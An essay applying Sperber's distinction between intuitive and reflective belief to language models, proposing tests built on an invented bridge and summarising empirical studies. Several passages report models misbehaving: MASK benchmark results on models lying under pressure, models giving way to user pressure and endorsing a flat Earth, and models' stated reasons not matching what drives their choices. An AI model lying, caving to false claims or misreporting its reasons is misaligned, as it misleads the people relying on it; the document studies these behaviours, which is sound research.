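A researcher could also give a language model the island test. The researcher would put the guide's remarks about the bridge and the karst in the model's context, then explain in a later message that the guide had the wrong island. The test is useful only if the researcher knows beforehand what each outcome would show. Nobody seems to have applied Sperber's distinction to language models by name, so the criteria below are an inference from what he wrote about people, and he has not endorsed them.

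### What "I believe" shows

The regress rules out the simplest criterion, that a model believes P if it says "I believe that P", because what makes P a belief is how P is used. Suppose a delivery company instructs its model to begin every answer with "I believe". When a customer asks about a parcel, the model answers, "I believe that your parcel is in Leeds," but then calculates the delivery time from Bristol. The calculation is better evidence than the opening words, which the model was instructed to use, and it suggests that the model is treating the parcel as being in Bristol.

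A model can also have a belief without claiming to have one. Developers can train a model to write that it is only a program and believes nothing. If that model books the 9:40 train because the 8:15 does not run on Sundays, it has still used a claim about Sunday trains as a premise.

When people say they believe something, they usually do. A model's words are weaker evidence, because it learned to write from texts full of people saying what they believed, and it might use "I believe" in the right places without having the belief. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about consciousness in *Deflating Deflationism*. Models plausibly produce first-person reports of experience because they were trained on such reports, so the reports give us little reason to think models are conscious.

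Some researchers look for a label inside the model instead. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) describe an internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which a model tags sentences as true or false and uses the tags to work out what to write. This account resembles the labelling view but avoids the regress because it requires the model to use the tags. If researchers could read a tag from the activations but it didn't affect what the model wrote, it would be no more a belief than the words "I believe" are.

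### Three questions about a claim

Suppose some state of a model carries a claim R. Sperber's account suggests asking three questions about it:

- Does the model freely use R as a premise, even when nobody has mentioned R?
- When the model merely reports that someone holds R, does it keep R out of its other reasoning?
- Does its use of R depend on a source that it represents, so that it stops using R if the source turns out to be unreliable?

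If a model uses a representation R freely, and keeps using it even if its source is discredited, R looks like an intuitive belief. R looks like a reflective belief if the model uses it only as long as the source is credible. If the model can report R and reason about the person who holds it, but never relies on R itself, it believes R in neither way, though it has still shown something like the ability to represent representations, which reflective belief requires.

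Schwitzgebel gives conditions that come close to free use. He uses "belief*" for a state like belief except that it need not involve conscious experience. A model believes* P if it consistently outputs P when asked, and often outputs P when it is relevant to something else. It must rarely deny P or profess ignorance of it, and it must commonly draw the obvious conclusions from P when they matter to what it is writing. This pattern must be fairly stable unless new evidence against P turns up.

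These conditions do not separate the two kinds of belief. A model might meet all of them for "real truffles are expensive" while always relying on the thought that everybody knows it. The question about the source is needed to tell the two apart. Even then the evidence is fallible, because a careful thinker also revises her plain beliefs when she learns that they came from a liar.

### Where a model might hold a claim

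The most obvious candidates for belief in a language model are facts recoverable from its weights. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at the time, from dispositional ones, which need not be. A sleeping woman, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations would encode occurrent ones.

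Information can be recoverable from a model's weights without being a belief. A model can state from its weights that Paris is the capital of France, that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, and that some people think the Earth is flat, but it should use only the claim about Paris without restriction. If it planned a walking tour of London and told customers they would meet Holmes, it would have failed to keep fiction separate from fact.

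Claims in the context are a second candidate. A user mentions that her daughter is allergic to nuts, and several messages later asks for a birthday cake recipe. If the model leaves out the almonds it would normally include, it has used the allergy as a premise without a reminder. But it will do so only in this conversation, unless the system saves the information.

This limitation matters if the philosopher Grace Helton is right that we are obliged to change our beliefs in response to strong counter-evidence, and that nobody can be obliged to do what they cannot do. It would follow that a state that cannot change in response to evidence is not a belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether this rules out beliefs in language models, whose weights usually stay fixed once people are using them. They answer that models do respond to evidence within a conversation,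 and that people forget things too. They suggest that even on Helton's view, a model could have occurrent beliefs, though what it stores in its weights would not count.

On Sperber's account, a fact that the model used freely would be in its data-base even if the model could never revise it. The important question for him is whether the model keeps using the old fact once the context contains better information.

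Some systems also write notes to a file and read them later. A note has no effect until the system copies it into the context, so on its own it is more like a diary entry than a belief. Its wording can show whether the system has kept track of a claim's source. If a user said that a report was due on Friday and the note reads "The user says the report is due on Friday", the claim is still embedded. If the note reads "The report is due on Friday", the system has disquoted the claim, and anyone can see this by reading the note, which isn't possible with a person's memory. But when the model reads the shorter note in a later conversation, it may treat the claim as fact or only as something an earlier conversation recorded.

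Finally, a model may make claims while playing a role. For example, a model asked to play a medieval physician who blames the plague on bad air might recommend sweet-smelling herbs and warn a patient to avoid marshes. It can draw any number of inferences from the claim about bad air, but so can someone who supposes it for the sake of argument. If the user then asks how plague really spreads and the model explains about fleas and bacteria, the claim has stayed inside the role. It would be more worrying if the user mentioned a real fever partway through and the model recommended herbs.

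### A bridge with two dates

Suppose developers train a model on thousands of documents about an invented bridge, the Tarn Bridge, all of which say that it opened in 1932. They first check that the model uses this date freely. When they ask whether a doctor who died in 1934 could have crossed the bridge, it answers that he could. When they ask it to list the town's anniversaries for the 2030s, it puts the bridge's centenary in 2032.

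In a new conversation, they give the model a page from the town archive that dates the opening to 1936. The archive has already answered several other questions correctly. The developers ask for the list of anniversaries without mentioning the bridge, and then add a message explaining that the archivist often made up dates. The model might respond in several ways:

| What the model has to do | It only reports the archive's date | It relies on the archive | It treats 1936 as plain fact |
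|---|---|---|---|
| State the year in the archive | 1936 | 1936 | 1936 |
| List the anniversaries for the 2030s | Centenary in 2032 | Centenary in 2036 | Centenary in 2036 |
| List them again after learning about the archivist | Centenary in 2032 | Centenary in 2032 | Centenary in 2036 |

The model's answer about the archive is the same in every case, so we learn very little from it. The list of anniversaries shows whether the model uses the new date at all. Only the second list distinguishes relying on the archive from treating 1936 as plain fact, just as only the guide's loss of credibility could distinguish the two kinds of belief on the island.

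A return to 2032 is still not conclusive. The model already had that date from its training, and the message about the archivist may have made it favour that date again. To check this, the developers could repeat the test with a bridge for which the archive is the model's only source. If the model had relied on the archive, it should now leave this bridge out or say that the bridge's date is doubtful.

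A model also loses track of a source less easily than a person does during a conversation. You may remember the time of the last train long after you have forgotten the railway employee who told you, but the archive page stays in the context, where the model can draw on it for every word it writes. Developers could delete the page after the model has written "The bridge opened in 1936" and keep the model's answer. If the model went on using 1936, it would no longer depend on having the page available, though it might be using its own earlier answer as a source.

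Suppose that the same page appears in a novel. The model should be able to work out that a character who left town for good in 1935 never crossed the bridge. It should also still put the real centenary in 2032. This would show that it can reason with a date without treating it as fact, as Mary does when she works out what Peter thinks about the shape of the Earth.

The novel also provides a check on the archive test. If the model changes its answer for the real centenary to 2036 after reading the novel, it may just be using whichever date came last. Its use of 1936 after reading the archive would then be poor evidence that it had trusted the archive.

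### Whether a model has only other people's text

Some philosophers would say such tests cannot show that a model believes anything about bridges. Everything a text-only model has learned comes from what people wrote, so perhaps it can take as fact only that people write certain things. It would then hold everything else reflectively at best, on the authority of those writers.

On Sperber's definitions, this argument already implies that the model has a data-base of intuitive beliefs. A reflective belief that the bridge opened in 1932 requires an intuitive belief such as "reliable people write that the bridge opened in 1932", so a model could not have only reflective beliefs. At most, the argument shows that the model's intuitive beliefs would all be about text.

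Where a belief came from does not settle how the believer holds it now. Most people learned from books and films that Antarctica is cold, yet they would pack a coat for a trip there without thinking about those sources. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing affects the model's activations, so there is a causal chain from cats to the model. A thing doesn't even have to cause its representation. A barometer represents a coming storm, although the storm does not cause the reading, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

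Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reject the related argument that a model can represent only words because it is trained only to predict the next word. They call this the redescription fallacy, since it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein compare training to human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced creatures that keep track of the truth about many things. Similarly, representing some physics may make it easier for a system to predict how a physics textbook continues.

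Sperber's idea that a report can give "experience by proxy" partly answers the argument. A report that a friend looked worried can stand in for seeing her face, but a model that has only processed text could not have seen it, so the report cannot replace an experience the model might have had. Its concept of a frown might then be like most people's concept of H2O, which they never apply just by looking.

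How serious this is depends on the model and on what makes a concept intuitive. Many current models process images as well as text, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that some represent a picture of a cat and the word "cat" in the same space. Sperber also counts a concept as intuitive if it figures in spontaneous inference. Someone blind from birth may conclude at once from a friend's tone that she is worried, without ever having seen a frown. If a model goes straight from "she frowned" to "she was worried" without applying a stated rule, its concept would at least behave like an intuitive one.

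Relying on other people for what words mean is different from relying on them for whether a claim is true. Millière and Buckner describe Emma Borg's view that a model's output can have meaning because the model defers to the linguistic community. A woman can defer to others about what "elm" means and still see for herself that the elm in her garden is leaning. Similarly, a model could rely on people for the meaning of every word it used without holding every claim on someone's authority.

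The opposite argument is that what a model retains in its weights looks like the contents of a data-base, because training does not preserve the sources of facts. Thousands of documents each change the weights slightly, and the model keeps no record of which document taught it that Paris is the capital of France. A child can similarly know what is in a drawer without being able to say who told her.

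The comparison is reasonable for a fact like this, which nearly all relevant documents agree on. But a model can lose the name of a source and still keep information about what kind of source it was, because predicting text well requires responding to the kind of text it is. A page that begins like a medical textbook will continue differently from one that begins like a post on an anti-vaccine forum, even when both are about the same vaccine. The model could therefore store the forum's claim in a form that amounts to "people who write like this say that R". As Sperber told Gergely, a reflective belief does not need a more precise source than that.

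Herrmann and Levinstein raise the possibility that a representation that seems to mark claims as true instead marks them as widely believed. Researchers test for a representation of truth with undisputed claims, but most Westerners also believe those claims, and scientists accept them. In Sperber's terms, the model might have stored "most people think that R" rather than R. Popular misconceptions would help to distinguish these cases, because many people believe them even though they are false.

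Later stages of training could also change what the model takes for fact. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning on human preferences selects for internal states that help a model give factually accurate answers. This selection could give those states the function of representing the world beyond the text. If so, a model may learn to rely on the textbook's claim about vaccines when answering a patient but still be able to produce the forum's claim on request.

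Neither argument about training text therefore settles the matter for all claims. Undisputed facts are the best candidates for intuitive belief, and claims that appear mainly in one kind of text are better candidates for something embedded. Classifying a particular claim requires testing how the model uses it.

### Which theories need a store

The most cautious position is that language models have no beliefs to test for. In 2022 Murray Shanahan, a cognitive scientist at Imperial College London, wrote that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't "really" know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein think he mistakenly infers how a system works from what its training rewards. His claim also leaves open whether a larger system built around a bare-bones model could know anything. In 2023 Shanahan and his colleagues emphasised how much a model's output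 can change when a user slightly rewords a question. This is a more serious difficulty, because such instability would count against belief on almost any theory.

According to Grzankowski and colleagues, the argument from sequence prediction works only if explaining a model's output by prediction competes with explaining it by belief, and is the better explanation. They doubt that the two usually compete. Nerve signals explain why a woman reaches for her umbrella, but this does not rule out that she believes it will rain. They also doubt that the prediction explanation is better, because "it predicts the next word" fits whatever the model writes, so we cannot use it to work out what the model will write. But if the model believes that the Tarn Bridge opened in 1932, we can predict that it will put the centenary in 2032.

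Philosophers disagree about whether a believer needs an inner store. Interpretationists such as Dennett say it does not, and Goldstein and Levinstein think a program that writes software is a good example in support of this view. The program breaks a task into parts, runs tests, and changes its plan when a test fails. The natural explanation is that it believed the code was correct, found out that it was not, and wants to satisfy the user.

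Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate to accept this explanation outright because the user sets the program's goals, and many programs keep nothing from one session to the next. Developers and users also influence the program's behaviour in ways that may not reflect one coherent set of aims. They conclude that it remains open whether models are disposed to act in the ways that belief requires.

Some interpretationists are more confident. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, as Millière and Buckner describe them, start from the fact that we ordinarily say models answer questions. They argue that answering makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that a model answers also justifies us in saying that it believes. But this argument doesn't identify what the model believes, which Sperber's distinction requires. A model that answers "1936"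 might believe that the bridge opened then, or that the archive says so, or only that the user wants the archive's date.

Schwitzgebel does not think belief requires a store either, but he thinks that conscious experience is part of ordinary belief. A model without any experience would be at best an in-between case, even if it had every belief*, the kind of belief that does not require experience. He expects people to drop the asterisk eventually. If a nurse's robot went to the drawer where it left the pills yesterday, found it empty and asked whether somebody had moved them, hardly anyone would bother to add that it only believed* the pills were there. Schwitzgebel did not think that the models of early 2025 had beliefs* about everything they discussed, because they changed their answers too readily, but they did much better on common knowledge such as the capital of France.

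Representationalists require a believer to have inner states that carry content and play the right role, though these states need not all be in one place. Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes the question easier to answer for models, because researchers can examine and alter everything inside a model, whereas its behaviour is more limited than a person's.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an inner state of this sort to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

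- **Accuracy:** it marks claims correctly on subjects where we would expect the model to know the truth.
- **Coherence:** it fits the logical relations between claims, so that a model that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true also marks "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or plants.
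- **Use:** the model relies on it in working out what to write.

The condition of use is close to Sperber's free use, but his account does not imply the other conditions. A person's data-base can contain mistakes, and it can be incoherent, as it was for the teacher who planned her term around two dates. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity partly on practical grounds, since a representation that took a different form for every topic would be hard to find. None of their conditions concerns the source of a claim, so a state that marked which claims reliable people make could meet all of them fairly well.

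Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute about whether models have minds. Elsewhere he uses the term "quasi-belief" for this purpose, and in his 2025 paper he uses *generalized propositional attitudes*, a category broad enough to apply to a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. He wants researchers to build *thought logs* that list a system's attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might record that the program has the goal of winning, gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and therefore has the goal of making that move.

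A thought log would have to record the two versions of the bridge test differently. Chalmers lists supposition as a separate attitude, so the log for the novel might read "Suppose: the bridge opened in 1936". Sperber doubts that the mind has a separate box for suppositions, and might expect "Judge: in the novel, the bridge opened in 1936". The model would give the same answers about the characters and the same date for the bridge's real centenary in either case, so researchers would have to find out how it encodes the 1936 date to choose between the two entries.

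Grzankowski and colleagues defend a similarly modest view. They treat people's widespread tendency to attribute mental states to models as evidence that models have such states, though later findings could overturn it. They think the attributions are safest for states that we can understand in undemanding terms, such as belief on Fodor's account, where it is an inner state with the right content and causal role. Even if human belief involves more than this, they argue, the account picks out a genuine kind of mental state, which they call *F-belief*. A model that used 1932 freely because some inner state represented that date would have an F-belief about the bridge. Sperber's intuitive beliefs also fit this description, so his distinction could apply to models even if they had nothing richer than F-beliefs.

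### Model, conversation or character

If something believes that the bridge opened in 1936, we still have to decide what the believer is. The same weights may serve millions of conversations at once, and only one of them may contain the archive page. If the believer is the model, meaning the weights, it is odd to say that it believes the date is 1936 while it gives 1932 in all the other conversations.

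Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might be a separate agent. If a user asks for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, the agent playing chess is trying to win and has no interest in poetry. Much of a model's instability would then be harmless, since different agents can disagree. The date in the archive could also be an intuitive belief, because the agent could use it wherever it was relevant within that conversation. The agent would take undisputed facts from the weights and the user's daughter's allergy from the context, and use both in the same way.

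But treating conversations as separate agents cannot explain every contradiction. If the model gives different dates for the bridge within one conversation, depending on how the user words the question and with no new information, the agent in that conversation has no stable belief about the date. Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the opposite response, that there is one agent with a constant aim, such as pleasing the user, and that it sometimes writes what it does not believe. If so, its inner states should stay the same while its answers change.

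The third possibility is that the believer is a character the model produces. On this view, the medieval physician's belief that bad air causes plague is a fact about a story, like Hamlet's belief that his uncle is a murderer. An actor can play Hamlet without suspecting his own uncle, and a model that drops the claim about bad air when the user needs real medical advice has similarly kept the claim within the role.

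The helpful assistant that most users meet is a harder case, because developers train models to behave like this character by default. It may be only another role, or it may be the nearest thing to the model's own point of view. One way to investigate is to check what carries over when the role changes. Suppose the assistant learns that a bridge has closed, and later in the same conversation the user asks the physician to plan a journey to a real patient. If the physician still talks about bad air but avoids the bridge, the closure has served as a premise in both roles. That makes the conversation a better candidate for the believer than either character.

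## What language models' answers and choices show

A model that keeps the medieval physician away from a closed bridge has used one piece of information in two roles. In September 2026 the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder looked for this kind of consistency on a larger scale. Their paper *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested whether a single degree of belief about a case could predict a model's answers to many different questions about it.

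Nine models answered 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases, 500 of each of three kinds. In the first kind, the model read a patient's medical details and judged whether she should have a test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which one player secretly works against the others, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and predicted which of two groups would have the higher average result.

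Three of the questions asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had the disease. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, and 12 of these came in matched sets of three. A set might include an instruction to say yes if the probability was above a third, a statement that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that won two points or lost one. Anyone who wanted the best result on average should answer all three the same way.

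### One estimate behind many decisions

Smolin and Wilder supposed that the model has a degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, about each case. Nobody can observe *z* directly, so it is what statisticians call a latent variable. Their main formula relates it to the model's decision on question *j*:

logit Pr(*aⱼ* = 1 | *z*) = *αⱼ* + *βⱼ* · logit(*z*)

Here *aⱼ* = 1 means the model says yes. The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 when *p* is one half and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. *αⱼ* measures how readily the model says yes to that question in general, and *βⱼ* measures how sharply its answer depends on *z*. Because *βⱼ* must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely.

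This restriction matters because behaviour can be predictable without involving any belief. In an essay on "LLM psychology", Wilder points out that one can also explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. The formula excludes such explanations, for example that a model recommends the test more often the surer it is that the patient is healthy.

The researchers fitted the formula to one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). Both figures were much lower for the weaker models.

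For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two kinds of wording, or two subjects, and tested it on a third. Replacing *z* with two numbers did not detectably improve the predictions. The answer to a single request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often said yes only at a higher *z* when the decision was framed as a bet.

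In these results, one estimate guides 13 decisions, which is considerable evidence that it meets Sperber's criterion of free use as a premise. However, all 16 questions were about the same unknown, and free use would also require the estimate to affect decisions when nobody had mentioned that unknown. For example, a model that thinks a patient probably has kidney disease should hesitate to recommend ibuprofen when she later asks about a sore knee, because ibuprofen can harm weak kidneys.

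The model also had the patient's details in its context each time, so it could have worked out the estimate afresh for every question. A doctor who read the same notes 16 times and reached the same view each time would not need to have stored that view between readings. So the estimate may be more like a tacit belief, which a person can quickly derive from what she has stored, than like an item in a database.

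Smolin and Wilder also tested how far such an estimate depends on the conversation. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. For example, a model whose reasoning happened to lead it to suspect a Werewolf player went on suspecting him. A model's answers after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict its answers after another, which suggests that some of the estimate comes from the weights.

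In the second stage, the model used its own earlier text as a premise. It may have treated "this player is probably the werewolf" as a fact, or accepted it because the earlier reasoning supported it. The experiment does not distinguish these possibilities, because nobody then showed the model a mistake in its reasoning.

### The reasons a model gives

According to Sperber, people hold reflective beliefs for reasons they have in mind, so one obvious way to look for such beliefs in a model is to ask for its reasons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested how well a model's stated reason matches what its choices depend on.

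In one task, the model chose between two drugs, aiming for the best outcome for patients over five years. Each drug had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither was better on all four. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most. Other tasks had the same structure but involved public policies or software. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

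They used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute:

logit(*p*) = *β*₀ + Σ *β_f* · *d_f*

In this formula, *p* is the probability that the model chooses option A, *d_f* is how much better A is than B on attribute *f*, and *β_f* is the weight of that attribute. The weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on 100 new problems. But the models named the attribute that contributed most, according to the weights, in only 61.0% of cases.

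Some of this disagreement is harmless, because when safety and efficacy contribute almost equally, a model can reasonably name either. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, the attribute the model named differed from the inferred one 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where one attribute was clearly ahead. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the drug's packaging, the models hardly ever named it, so they were not naming attributes at random.

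Freedman and Toni then took 314 cases where the stated and inferred attributes differed, and removed the information about one or the other. The model's choice changed in 59.2% of cases when they removed the inferred attribute, but in only 36.0% when they removed the stated one. So the stated reason had some influence, but in these cases the choice usually depended more on the inferred attribute.

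The models were small and the choices artificial, and the researchers claim to have found only a weak and local form of belief. Still, the result is a reason for caution about reflective belief. A model that cites an archive when it gives 1936 as the year the Tarn Bridge opened may still use that date after learning that the archive is unreliable. Another model might give the date without a source but stop using it once the archive was discredited.

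### Lying and giving way

A model may also assert something it does not otherwise treat as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to measure how often this happens. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when under no pressure to lie, provided the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

The test begins with a prompt that pressures the model to deny a claim. For example, the claim might be that more than 5% of Americans were poor in 2020, when the true figure was 11.4%, and the prompt might ask for a press statement that would benefit from a lower figure. The researchers then ask about the claim neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no claim. Finally, another language model extracts what the first model said each time, and a program compares the results. The model has lied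 if its statement contradicts its neutral answers. If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the researchers record that the model has no belief about the claim.

The test covered 30 models widely used in early 2025, with 1,500 examples. In a published list of ten of them, the proportion of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These figures are weak evidence about current models.

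The benchmark is useful here mainly because it identifies a belief by a pattern of answers instead of a single assertion. But it does not test whether a false figure would be confined to the press statement if the same conversation moved on to other topics, because it asks the neutral questions without the pressure. Its definition of belief also covers both of Sperber's kinds. A person might answer "11.4%" five times because she takes it as plain fact, or because she trusts the official statistics and has them in mind each time.

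Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, since these might change what the model believed. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) instead tried to make models abandon a belief within one conversation. They chose five false statements: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. Each model first rejected the statement. The user then appealed to friendship and trust, raised sceptical doubts about the model's training data, exploited its earlier concessions, and criticised the way it argued. The researchers counted a model as abandoning its belief if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement.

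All eight models tested in October 2025, which included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave way to appeals to trust, usually within three to eight turns. The researchers tested eight successors in February 2026, and all of these eventually gave way too. Some, notably Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to trust but gave way later, after sceptical arguments or criticism of how they were arguing.

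The study counted one failure in five runs as giving way, and it does not report how often each model gave way. It also did not test people with the same conversations. It therefore shows that these commitments can fail, but not that they fail often or that people would do better.

The sceptical arguments are interesting from Sperber's point of view because they cast doubt on the source of everything a model has learned. One includes the line "If the data is wrong, you are wrong." A model that held the Earth to be round only on the authority of its training texts might suspend judgement once it doubted them, so the February models' behaviour could be a sign of reflective belief. It is simpler, though, to suppose that both generations were giving in to pressure and that the newer one could resist more kinds of it. The user gave the February models no evidence that the texts were wrong, and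 appeals to friendship, which have nothing to do with sources, had also worked on the earlier models.

It is also unclear whether the models changed anything beyond what they said. After accepting that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described a sun that circles above a vast plain like a lamp. A novelist could write the same description without believing it. Sokol and colleagues discouraged hypothetical agreement and did not count openly hypothetical answers, but they accept that a model may have been pretending without saying so.

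One way to check is to ask the model, later in the same conversation, how long it takes to fly from Santiago to Sydney. On the usual flat-Earth map, which has the North Pole at its centre, these cities are so far apart that no airliner could make the trip. If the model's answer is about 13 hours across the South Pacific, it is still reasoning from a round Earth.

### When a user believes something false

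A model that insulates a user's false belief must at least be able to acknowledge that he holds it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could do this, using 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, each turned into 13 questions. In one question, a user says he believes that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis, then asks whether he believes it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not knuckle cracking causes arthritis. GPT-4o replied that the answer could not be determined.

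Across 15 models, models confirmed that a user held a belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. When the false belief belonged to a third person, such as James or Mary, the rate was 80.7%.

A larger version of the study, covering 24 models, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the belief was the user's own. When it was someone else's, the models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%. For older models the figures were 38.6% and 15.5%. The models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

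The results for Mary are strong evidence that at least the newer models can represent a false claim as something a person believes. A model that attributes a false belief to Mary has represented that belief, and it needs only the same ability to attribute one to the user.

Alternatively, the models may tend to check facts. People seldom ask an assistant whether they themselves believe something. Someone who says "I believe that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis" usually wants to know whether he is right, and a helpful assistant will tell him. On this explanation, the models can represent the user's belief but answer the question of whether it is true.

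*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) compared these explanations by varying how the user expresses the belief. The study used 18 expressions to test ten models with public weights. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap rose to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points less accurate when the claim was true.

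The models' accuracy depends heavily on wording, which an inability to represent false beliefs would not explain. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims was at least 73% when the user said he was 80% confident, but it fell by 18 to 48 points when he said he was 100% confident, even though both wordings attribute a belief to him. The reversal with "seriously doubt" also fits a habit of correcting people, because a user who doubts a true claim is mistaken, as is one who believes a false claim.

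The researchers then classified 9,000 of the models' written chains of reasoning. In 42.9% of them, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these chains led to the right answer only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. To find out whether checking caused the mistakes, Nguyen and Salim added instructions to the prompt. With four expressions of belief, such as "think" and "suppose", the results for false claims were as follows:

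| Instruction | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Must check facts | 37.2% |
| May check facts | 56.8% |
| Must not check facts | 80.7% |

This is good evidence for the habit, but the correct answer was always yes, and telling the models not to check facts might have made them more likely to say yes to anything. The researchers varied the position of "Yes" in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for the word itself. Questions such as "Do I *not* believe it?" would settle whether the models simply favor "Yes", but the researchers leave these for later work.

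They found some further evidence against a mere preference for yes. While Llama 3.1 8B was answering, they reduced its attention to the claim (how strongly the claim's words influenced what it wrote next). The model then confirmed 71% of false beliefs, up from 59%. When asked whether the false claims were true, it still answered correctly 80% of the time, down from 83%. The same change did little or nothing for the other models.

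The models' habit of checking facts probably explains most of the failures, though the smallest models may also have trouble with the task itself. Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs with no special instruction, while Llama 3.2 3B confirmed only 66% even when told not to check facts.

The models that scored low on this test rejected the false claim so firmly that they did not report the user's belief in it. A low score is therefore not a failure of insulation in Sperber's sense, which would require a model to start treating a claim as true after being told that a user believes it.

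*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether a reported claim affects a model's other judgments. Suppose a model reads that the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, and judges that it has probably rained. It then learns that there is a water-splashing festival nearby, which makes rain less likely. Jhang presented sentences like the one about the festival either as something else the model had learned or after the words "Someone said that", and compared the probability the model gave to the original conclusion before and after the added sentence.

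New information moved the probabilities in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of the 15 models and settings tested, the same information moved them less when it was presented as hearsay than when it was stated as fact, but only by 2 to 9 points. So the models partly distinguished hearsay from fact, but used both as evidence.

This may be reasonable, because people who mention a festival are usually right, and Jhang does not claim to know how far the probabilities should have moved. It also leaves Sperber's question open, because a model would give less weight to hearsay either if it had stored "there is a festival" with less confidence or if it had stored only "someone said that there is a festival" and reasoned from that report.

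### Taking away the source

The archive test for the Tarn Bridge discredits a source after the model has begun to use its claim, so it works only if the model responds to how reliable sources are. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, a 2026 study, provides some evidence that models do. The study kept a false claim and its source the same but varied how often the source had supposedly been right before. Models followed the claim more often when the source had a better record.

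Models differ a good deal, however, in how much a source's stated reliability affects their answers. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports how often four models adopted a wrong answer from a source described as 20%, 50% or 90% reliable. For Gemma the rate rose from 1.3% at the lowest reliability to 58.6% at the highest, and for Claude from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT's rate rose only from 7.4% to 9.6%, while Qwen's stayed between 25% and 29% throughout. If a model like Qwen kept using the archive's date after learning that the archivist made things up, this would not show that it had stored the date as plain fact, because it might be ignoring what it had read about the archivist.

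A model can also identify the more reliable source but give that reliability little weight when it chooses. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models identified the more reliable of two sources at least 99% of the time, but swapping the sources' records changed the models' choices by no more than 4 percentage points.

Some models judge a source by more than its track record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), an informant made the same forecasts in every condition but credited them either to a measuring post or to a spirit. Every model tested relied on the informant less for other claims about nature when the informant credited a spirit.

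In these experiments the model learned how reliable a source was before it began to rely on the source's claim. *Lost with a Map* (2026) comes closer to testing what happens when support is removed after that point. It measured how much an earlier statement influenced a model by hiding the statement while the model answered. Averaged over eight models, the effect was 14.66 on the study's scale while the statement was current and 6.31, less than half as much, after a later statement had replaced it. But a user who moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday has not shown herself to be unreliable, so we cannot tell from this result what would happen if she had.

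A fuller test could go like this:

1. The researchers invent forty facts about a town, so that the model has no other information about them. The town archive supplies half, and a surveyor supplies the rest. Both sources have already answered several questions correctly.
2. The model makes decisions that depend on these facts, such as planning a school trip, although nobody mentions the facts or their sources. As Smolin and Wilder did, the researchers use many differently worded tasks to estimate how strongly the model relies on each fact. They keep only facts from the two sources on which it relies equally.
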